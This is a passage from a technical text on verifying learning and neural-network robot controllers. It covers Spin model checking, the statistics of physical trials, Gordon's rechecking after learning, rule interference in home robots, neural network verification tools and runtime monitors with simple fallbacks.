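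Finding no forbidden steps is weaker evidence. Twenty five-minute runs at two steps per second give 12,000 steps, so the log can cover only about that many states. The refined abstract model has up to 2.9 million states when it includes a weight for the middle antenna. Even in the states the log covers, the robot may have taken only its most common next step. A missed touch that happens once in 100,000 readings would probably not appear.

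The check can show that a model is too narrow, but not that it is precise enough to be useful, because a model that allows every conceivable step would be consistent with any log.

### Counterexamples as driving plans

The Glasgow group later used model checking on a physical robot. They used counterexamples to decide what the vehicle should do next, rather than checking a finished controller.

Pagojus, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Real-time Overtaking Planning*, began with a simulated car on a straight road with oncoming traffic. A program inserted the positions of nearby cars into a Promela template, and Spin checked the property that the car never completes an overtake. A counterexample was therefore a list of actions, such as changing lane and accelerating, that took the car past the others without a crash in the model. The first counterexample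 might include pointless lane changes, so the team ordered the options in the `do` block so that Spin would find sensible plans first.

Spin's search took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the verifier and exchanging data with the simulator took about 3 seconds. At its normal speed of 25.2 km/h, the car would cover 21 metres in those 3 seconds. The team paused the simulation while Spin ran, which would be impossible on a real road.

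The simulated car made twelve drives, each lasting until something went wrong. In total, it covered 525 km and overtook 2,672 vehicles, and the model checking always produced a plan. Eleven drives ended because of sensor errors, most often a reported gap between two cars where there was none. The twelfth ended when the car spun after a steering failure. All twelve failures violated assumptions in the Promela model. The simulator's range finder caused the sensor errors, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often real sensors fail, but a search that starts from a false reading can produce a dangerous plan on a real car too.

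The model's coarse distances also caused problems. It divided the road into 21-metre segments, and an oncoming car's position within its segment could change the time available by up to three seconds. The team therefore banned the car from the segments on either side of an oncoming vehicle. This margin sometimes ruled out the only escape, so they added a second model without the margin for emergencies.

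### Trials of the planning robot

To remove the delay, Chandler, Miller and colleagues wrote a small checker that runs inside the robot's own program (*Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, 2023). The model's structure is fixed, so the robot only updates it with the latest sensor readings and doesn't compile anything. Chandler's thesis describes the evidence from this first version as anecdotal, and larger trials followed.

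The robot in the 2025 paper is a cheap wheeled machine with a Raspberry Pi computer and a laser scanner that completes about five scans a second. When it detects an obstacle ahead, it builds a model with 15 states and searches for a sequence of 90-degree turns and straight drives that leads to open floor. It then discards the model. The robot plans but does not learn, since nothing it experiences changes how it responds later.

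Chandler and colleagues compared it with a reactive version that could plan only one step, testing both in a cul-de-sac and in a "playground", a closed area containing a cul-de-sac and a free-standing object. Chandler's thesis adds a third test in which the robot had to get past an obstacle and stop at a goal. The comparison method in that test could also plan ahead by simulating its moves, but considered only one obstacle at a time.

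| Scenario | Runs per method | Collisions: model-checking planner | Collisions: comparison method | Longest planning time (model checking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cul-de-sac | 45 | 0 | 3 | 18.76 ms |
| Playground | 2, of five minutes each | 0 | 6 | 21.62 ms |
| Reaching a goal | 30 | 0 | 14 | 120.3 ms, or 83.7 ms with a limited search |

In the cul-de-sac, each method had 15 runs from each of three starting positions. Fifteen runs without a collision give a 95 percent upper bound of about 18 percent on the failure rate, so a robot that collides in one of every six runs from a given position could still have produced this result. Pooling all 45 runs lowers the bound to 6.4 percent, but that bound applies only to an equal mix of the three positions.

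The difference in collisions is also weak evidence that planning helped. All three runs with a collision used the one-step version, but that would happen by chance about one time in eight if both methods were equally likely to collide. The planner's significantly shorter routes are better evidence. In the playground, the one-step version got stuck in the cul-de-sac for 89 seconds in one run and spent 79 seconds there in the other. The planner never went back in, although in one run it spent 12 seconds steering away from the entrance.

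In the third test, the model-checking planner reached the goal in all 30 runs and the comparison method in 13, a difference that is hard to explain by luck. But the test used only one layout and its mirror image, and the 2025 paper describes what appears to be the same goal-directed extension as "brittle and prone to failure". The perfect score is therefore probably weak evidence of how the planner would perform in other rooms.

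The version of the goal-directed model-checking planner without a search limit missed Chandler's hard deadline of 100 milliseconds. Its planning time averaged 57.4 milliseconds, but its slowest plan took 120.3 milliseconds, and a hard deadline applies to every plan. Chandler nevertheless concluded that both versions of the planner met the deadline.

Chandler also lists weaknesses in the trials. An observer counted a collision when the robot made a distinct sound, so could have missed quiet ones. After the goal tests, Chandler found a bug that had sometimes made the robot overlook an obstacle to the side and take an extra turn. The robot still reached the goal each time, but the tested code differed slightly from what Chandler had intended.

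### Where the proofs met the floor

The 2025 paper also contains two informal proofs: that the robot can't get trapped in a corner by alternating between left and right turns, and that no obstacle can enter a safe zone around the robot while it drives straight. Both assume that the surroundings don't move, the robot carries out its actions accurately enough and the scanner's noise stays within limits.

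Physical runs cast doubt on some of these assumptions. In pilot runs, the robot veered strongly to the right when it was supposed to drive straight, so the team balanced the starting positions. They also tried the method on a second robot with a newer scanner. In one of its nine runs, the robot avoided something that wasn't there because the scanner had reported "ghost" points, which dust or a fault in the scanner's software may have caused. The robot hit nothing, but a proof that assumes limited noise doesn't cover that run.

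The corner proof rules out alternating left and right turns but not other loops, such as repeatedly turning round between parallel walls. In the playground, the robot once needed three turn-round plans in a row to get out of the cul-de-sac.

The most instructive mismatch between the proof and the trials was the width of the strip that the robot monitors ahead. The proof requires the strip to be as wide as the safe zone, but the team made it narrower in the trials so that the robot could fit through tight passages. An obstacle could therefore enter the zone from one side without the robot detecting it, and the robot's tail could hit it during the next turn. No trial exposed this problem. The researchers found it by comparing the proof's conditions with the robot's settings, which takes far less time than another 45 runs.

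### A physical robot that learns

*Replicating associative learning of rodents with a neuromorphic robot* (Liu, Bai and An, 2025) is a better example of physical evidence about learning. Neuromorphic computing imitates nerve cells, and this robot learns with 19 simulated ones. It drives around an arena 2.6 metres across that contains red walls and road bumpers. At first it turns away only when it feels the vibration of a bumper, which serves as the reflex signal. After it has felt the vibration while seeing red often enough, it turns away when it sees red, even without the vibration, so the colour serves as the earlier warning.

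The robot strengthens the link with Oja's rule:

- Δw = η · y · (x − y · w)

Here x is the signal for red, y is the activity of the neuron that responds, w is the learned weight and η sets the speed of learning. Like the older rules that Porr and Wörgötter criticised, this one uses the output, so an increase in a weight can cause further increases. The subtracted term prevents this by stopping the weight from rising once y · w reaches x.

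Liu and colleagues report that the robot avoided collisions in 35 percent of trials before learning, 75 percent during learning and 90 percent afterwards. The rate in simulation was 95 percent. In one of a set of ten physical trials, the robot still ran into bumpers after the first 30 seconds. The paper is less clear about how fast the robot learned, giving 10 to 15 trials in one place and an average of 5.6 in another.

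The large improvement shows that this kind of learning can work outside a simulator, but ten trials are too few to show that the robot learns reliably. With one failure in ten, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 39 percent. Ten trials also can't distinguish a true success rate of 90 percent from one of 95 percent, so they are little help in estimating the size of the reality gap.

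More trials of the same kind would lower the bound, but they wouldn't show whether a different starting point or order of encounters could teach the robot the wrong thing. The robot started from the centre each time, and the red walls and bumpers were together in one quarter of the arena. If the robot crossed a bumper while a red toy was in view elsewhere, it might learn to avoid the toy. The success rate wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because a robot that needlessly avoids every red object has no collisions.

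Using a Promela model of the red weight, Spin could search many orders of encounters, including those in which the robot never learns to treat red as a warning. Somebody would still have to work out what the camera detects from each position and check that against the real camera.

### Choosing which trials to run

Physical trials of a learning robot are slow because each one should start from untrained weights. If training, testing and resetting take ten minutes, 300 learning histories take 50 hours. Bringing the bound down to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 histories, or 5,000 hours, and the antennas may wear so much in that time that the robot in the last trials is no longer the same as in the first.

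Some trials are also dangerous. A robot that fails to avoid a stairwell, for example, may fall down the stairs. The tester can instead mark the edge with tape on a flat floor and count crossings, but a drop sensor will have nothing to detect and needs a separate test. Soft posts protect the robot, though they may bend its antennas differently from wooden ones.

The same trial can turn out differently when repeated, because a small error in placing the robot, a patch of dust or a lower battery charge can affect whether an antenna touches a post. The tester should record the floor conditions, battery voltage and starting weights for every run, because a failure may be impossible to reproduce without them.

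Since trials are expensive, it makes sense to use Spin to find which assumptions matter most. The modeller can loosen one assumption at a time until a property fails. Suppose `clean` passes when turns may be up to 10 degrees out but fails at 11. If the largest measured error is 4 degrees, a few more tests are probably enough. If it is 9, the tester should concentrate on turns, especially on slippery floors with a low battery. The counterexample at 11 degrees also shows where to put the posts and which turn to watch. If `clean` fails as soon as an antenna misses a single touch, the tester should spend the time on the antennas instead.

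The same approach would work for the planning robot's safe zone. A model with the actual width of the watched strip would probably produce a run in which the robot passes a box at its side, meets a second box ahead and swings its tail into the first as it turns. A tester could set up this situation with two boxes in a few minutes. The cul-de-sac runs might never have produced it, however many times the team repeated them.

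Trials chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often the robot will fail in use. If it fails three out of ten tests built from counterexamples, that doesn't mean it will fail 30 percent of the time in a living room, because the tester picked the hardest cases. If it passes all ten, the usual upper bound of 26 percent on the failure rate applies only to those set-ups. To estimate the rate in use, the tester needs a separate set of runs with layouts drawn at random from the kinds of room where the robot will work.

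## When learning continues or the controller is a neural network

Physical trials can take weeks, and a robot that goes on learning afterwards may end up with a controller that nobody tested. Proofs have the same problem, so the modeller needs to know which of these claims a result supports:

- A frozen controller is safe, meaning one whose weights no longer change.
- Every controller that the learning rule can produce is safe, including while the weights are changing.
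- The robot stays safe after changes that the model left out, such as a new learning rule or an instruction that the owner adds.

### Frozen weights and changing weights

Suppose the example three-antenna robot has had four hits, and its left and middle antennas both touched the post before each one. `wL` and `wM` are now 4, and `wR` is 0. The modeller writes these values into the model as constants, removes `learn()`, and uses Spin to check that the robot never drives over the edge of a stairwell. A post stands near the stairs, and the robot's left antenna can brush it in passing. With `wL` at 4, the robot drives on after the touch, and Spin finds no error.

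If learning continues, a fifth hit of the same kind raises `wL` to 5. The next time the robot brushes that post, it turns right and drives over the edge. The proof was correct for the controller with the old weights, but the robot no longer uses them. Spin can find this fall only if it stores the weights along with the position and heading, and the model runs `learn()` at every step. The search then includes the run in which the fifth hit happens before the robot brushes the post.

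Checking every frozen controller separately is a poor substitute because it can report failures in controllers that never occur. Three weights from 0 to 10 have 1,331 combinations, but the robot can reach at most 56 of them, because each hit raises `wM` by 1 and at most one of the outer weights by 1, and the hits stop once `wM` reaches 5. A failure with `wL` at 5 and `wM` at 0 would be a false alarm, since `wL` never exceeds `wM`.

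Checking the old and new controllers separately can also miss failures caused by switching between them. A weight might rise when the robot is 10 cm from the edge, in a position it would never have reached with the new weights. Both controllers can pass when checked from the usual starting positions, even though switching at that point makes the robot fall.

A model that includes the learning rule covers only the changes that rule makes. If a software update lowers the threshold from 5 to 3, the earlier search no longer applies.

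### Rechecking after a change

The simplest response is for the robot to keep its old controller while a program builds the new model and checks every property, and to adopt the change only if all the properties hold. Because of the changeover problem, the search has to start from every state in which the robot might adopt the change. A check that takes several minutes is acceptable for a monthly software update, but a robot that revises its plans while it works may not be able to wait that long.

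In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Gordon looked for ways to shorten or skip the recheck after an agent learns. Each agent's plan is a state machine, and each transition has a condition specifying which actions trigger it. In the paper's example, a Mars lander has two rovers. One property to check is that the nearer rover never delivers samples while the lander is transmitting. Another, a response property, is that if the far rover delivers something, the lander eventually receives something.

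Learning makes small changes to the transitions. Gordon proves which changes always preserve a property that held before:

| Change to a plan | "Never" properties | Response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its condition | Preserved | Preserved |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Move a condition to an existing transition from the same state, or make the plan stay in that state | Preserved for a single plan; not guaranteed if several agents have their own plans | Not guaranteed |
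| Move a condition to a new transition to another state | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Deleting or narrowing a transition only removes runs, so it cannot break a property that held on every run, just as with a model repair that only removes runs. But it can also remove every run, and the property then passes only because no run is left to violate it. The learner therefore still has to check that the plan permits some behaviour.

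Moving a condition to an existing transition makes no new action reachable in a single plan, so "never" properties still hold. But the move can create an endless loop. In one of Gordon's examples, every action *a* must eventually lead to an action *d*. After learning, the plan stays in the same state after *a*, so the agent can repeat *a* forever.

With several agents, the same kind of move can produce a new combination of states. If the lander learns to stay in its transmitting state instead of switching to receiving, it can still be transmitting when the nearer rover starts to deliver. The "never" property then fails, although the lander has no new actions.

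The example robot has a similar problem. Raising `wL` from 4 to 5 moves a condition, because a left touch now makes the robot turn instead of drive on. The stairwell property depends on both the robot and the floor, so this change could break it, even though it looks harmless in the controller alone because the robot could already turn. If we treat the floor as a second state machine, we have the case with several plans, where Gordon's guarantee no longer holds.

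For changes without a guarantee, Gordon rechecks only what the change could affect. The search starts from the states where the changed transition begins and follows that transition first. This method assumes the property held before the change. In tests with three agents of 45 states each, it cut the average rechecking time from 0.40 seconds to 0.0018 seconds for a "never" property, and from 0.77 seconds to 0.09 seconds for a response property.

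Gordon's fastest method for response properties does no search. When learning widens a transition's condition, the method examines only that transition and rejects the change unless it is clearly harmless. With the 45-state agents, it took about six millionths of a second, compared with 2,870 seconds for a full recheck, making it almost half a billion times faster. It never accepts a harmful change, but half of its verdicts on these plans were false alarms. The comparison also somewhat favors the fast method, because the full recheck found an average of 12,553 violations, when one is enough to reject a change.

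Gordon's methods don't handle probabilities or time limits, and they assume one small change at a time. They are better suited to a robot that occasionally edits a rule than to a neural network, where a single training step may adjust every weight.

### Teaching a home robot new rules

Owners can change a robot too. Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, studied people teaching new behaviours to the Care-O-bot, the rule-based home robot from the section on writing the model. If P(b) is the set of conditions that must all hold before behaviour b runs, their checker looks for two main problems:

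- b₁ overrides b₂ if P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and b₁ has the higher priority. Then b₂ never runs.
- b₁ interferes with b₂ if P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and their priorities are equal. Then b₂ might never run.

For example, an existing rule sends the robot to the kitchen whenever the fridge door is open. The user adds a lower-priority rule: if the fridge door is open and someone is on the sofa, go to the sofa and tell them. Whenever the new rule's conditions hold, the old rule's condition holds too, so the robot always goes to the kitchen. The checker takes less than a second to compare a new behaviour with the existing ones.

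Twenty people aged 26 to 69 took part, eight of whom had programmed robots before. They played newly hired technicians setting up the robot for a fictional older woman called Ethel. Each of the two sets of tasks contained a conflict. In one, switching on the kettle was supposed to send the robot to both the kitchen and the sofa. Half the participants had the checker for the first set and half for the second. All of them could try each behaviour on the real robot, so those without the checker might see it do the wrong thing but got no explanation.

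Participants rated the system's help in resolving inconsistencies at an average of 4.0 out of 5 with the checker and 3.3 without it. For help in understanding interference, the averages were 4.45 and 3.8. Both differences were statistically significant. Ratings of general usability barely changed, at 80 and 78 out of 100. Programming experience made no significant difference, though with groups of 8 and 12, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. These results are ratings, so they don't measure how many conflicts participants fixed.

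The checker compares rules without searching their possible runs, so it misses some conflicts. Suppose one rule sends the robot to the front door when the doorbell rings, and another sends it to the kitchen when the fridge opens. Neither set of conditions contains the other, so the user gets no warning, although both events can happen at once. A model checker would examine that case. Koay and colleagues decided against using one because its counterexamples would be hard to explain to users, but they suggest adding one later.

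### Why Spin can't search a deep network

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, and a deep network has many layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. If the weights are frozen, a Promela model could call the network as embedded C code.

A neural network controller is hard to verify because it has so many possible inputs. Even an image of 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions. Testing a sample of them proves little about the rest, because small changes to an image can produce very different outputs. If the network also keeps learning, each state Spin stores has to include the network's weights, and a million weights take up about 4 MB.

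Other methods avoid listing states one by one. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) sort 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 into eight categories, one of which is model checking. They find that scaling to large models and testing in the real world remain weak points.

### Proving what a network outputs

One approach calculates limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. For example, a very small network might have one input, *x*, which is how far an antenna bends, from 0 to 1. One hidden unit computes 50*x*, another computes 30*x*, and the robot turns by the difference in degrees. A strong touch, with *x* between 0.8 and 1, must turn the robot by at least 15 degrees.

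The true range is 16 to 20 degrees, so the requirement holds. A simple calculation puts 50*x* between 40 and 50 and 30*x* between 24 and 30, so the difference lies between 10 and 26. This range contains every true output, but it is too wide to prove the requirement because the calculation ignores that both units receive the same *x*. Splitting the inputs into eight equal ranges and repeating the calculation gives a turn of at least 15.25 degrees in each, which proves the requirement for all of the infinitely many inputs.

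Modern tools use tighter limits and choose their splits better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 of them, with α,β-CROWN in first place. A correct proof or counterexample earned a tool 10 points, a wrong answer lost it 150, and running out of time earned it nothing. Eleven teams entered, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

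Rounding causes trouble even for these tools, because many of their algorithms assume exact arithmetic while a real network runs with limited precision. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample that met the output conditions only to within 0.0001 still earned full points, but it couldn't overturn another tool's proof. A robot designer should leave a margin much larger than 0.0001.

These proofs usually cover one calculation by a network with fixed weights. They don't show where a series of turns will take the robot, or whether the camera's input will fall within the range the proof covers. Some methods also let the weights vary. Newcomb and Ochoa describe one that bounds the output when every weight lies in a known interval.

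In the small network, suppose learning can change the weight of 50 to anything from 45 to 55 and the weight of 30 to anything from 27 to 33. A strong touch might then produce a turn of only 9.6 degrees, which violates the 15-degree requirement. The simple calculation still proves a turn of at least 3 degrees for every network in that range. If the learning code keeps the weights within those limits, this 3-degree minimum holds however long training continues.

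### Including perception errors

Another approach replaces the camera and its network with a table of how often the network is wrong. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, collect images for each state *s* of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, and count how often the network gives each estimate *y*:

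- α(s, y) = images from state s with estimate y ÷ all images from state s
- P(s, s′) = the sum of α(s, y) over every y that makes the controller take the vehicle from s to s′

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which each step has a known probability that depends only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can calculate the chance of reaching an error state. The size of the network no longer matters because the model contains only the network's error rates.

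Those rates can vary greatly with the conditions. Watson and colleagues studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps guide aircraft along taxiways. It estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. The researchers therefore built a separate model for each condition, and their method can put an upper limit on the probability of an error even when the order of bright and dark stretches is unknown.

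Combining data from bright and dark rooms can understate the chance of a collision. Suppose a camera network on the example robot misses a post in 5 percent of images in bright rooms and 40 percent in dark ones, and the robot hits the post if the network misses it in two images in a row. If the errors are independent, the collision chance is 0.25 percent in bright rooms and 16 percent in dark ones, which averages 8.1 percent if half the rooms are dark. Combining all the images first gives a miss rate of 22.5 percent, and therefore a collision chance of only 5.1 percent.

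Errors in successive images are probably not independent. A reflection that hides a post in one image will probably hide it in the next, so the true chance of a hit in a bright room could be close to 5 percent instead of 0.25 percent. The table of error rates can't represent this unless the state also includes the cause of the repeated error.

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes models that allow for uncertainty in the probabilities, which helps when data are limited. These models still don't cover a room unlike any in the data. If the network keeps learning, someone also has to measure its errors again.

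### A monitor with a simple fallback

Engineers can also check each of the network's outputs before the robot acts on it, instead of verifying the network itself. This is a form of runtime monitoring, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* lists among the main methods for learned robot controllers. An older design, the simplex architecture, pairs a complex controller with a simpler, more reliable one. If the complex controller's output could take the system outside a safe region, the simple controller takes over until someone restarts or upgrades the system.

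*Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Safe, Real-Time Robot Path Planning* (Ionescu, 2021) adapts this for a network that keeps learning. The network plans a path for an industrial robot arm, and an acceptance test checks whether the path crosses an obstacle. If it does, the arm uses a path from a simple planning algorithm instead. The system collects the inputs on which the network failed, uses them to retrain it, and installs the new version while the robot is in use. Training takes about 10,000 samples, compared with roughly a million for an earlier design of this kind.

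Every new version of the network has to pass the same acceptance test, so retraining doesn't weaken it. But the test can't catch problems it doesn't measure. Ionescu's planner plans the path of the tool at the end of the arm and ignores the joints, so an elbow might hit something that the tool avoids. Partly for that reason, the design physically restricts access to the area around the arm.

### Where Spin still fits

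Spin can check the discrete logic around the network, such as when the fallback takes over. The model doesn't need the network itself, because an open choice can stand for any output it might produce. Suppose a network drives the example robot, which now has a range finder. The robot moves 10 cm per step and needs another 5 cm to brake. The fallback is to brake and turn on the spot:

```promela
int  gap = 200;      /* clear distance ahead, in cm */
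bool go, moving;

inline control()
{
  if                                /* the network: any output */
  :: go = true
  :: go = false
  fi;
  if
  :: go && gap > 10 ->              /* the monitor permits driving */
     gap = gap - 10; moving = true
  :: else ->                        /* brake and turn on the spot */
     if
     :: moving -> gap = gap - 5; moving = false
     :: else -> skip
     fi;
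     assert(gap > 0);
     any(gap, 199); gap++           /* any clearance after the turn */
  fi
}
```

The assertion fails when a box is 12 cm ahead, because the monitor permits another step whenever the distance is more than 10 cm. That step leaves the robot 2 cm from the box, but it needs 5 cm to brake. Changing the limit to 15 cm fixes this, and Spin can then prove the assertion for every sequence of outputs. The proof covers a network with a billion weights, or one that changes after every step, as long as the boxes stay still and the range finder and brakes work as modelled.

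Spin has not verified that the network recognises boxes or drives sensibly. The robot can still stay safe if the network is wrong, because a correct monitor blocks any command from which the fallback could no longer recover. I find this argument convincing for collisions with stationary boxes, provided somebody has measured the braking distance.

It is much weaker for liveness properties. In the model above, the network might never output a command to drive, and the robot would turn on the spot forever without violating the assertion. The designer could make the fallback drive the robot somewhere useful after 20 steps without progress, then return control to the network, but the network could keep steering back to the same corner in another endless loop. Switching permanently to the fallback avoids that loop but gives up whatever the network does better. Spin is well suited to comparing these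 rules because they involve only a few modes and counters.

The monitor also needs information that doesn't depend on the network. If the robot's only measure of distance comes from the same camera-based neural network that steers it, a box the network fails to detect will be missing from the monitor's data too. Even a monitor whose logic has passed every check in Spin may then let the robot drive into the box.
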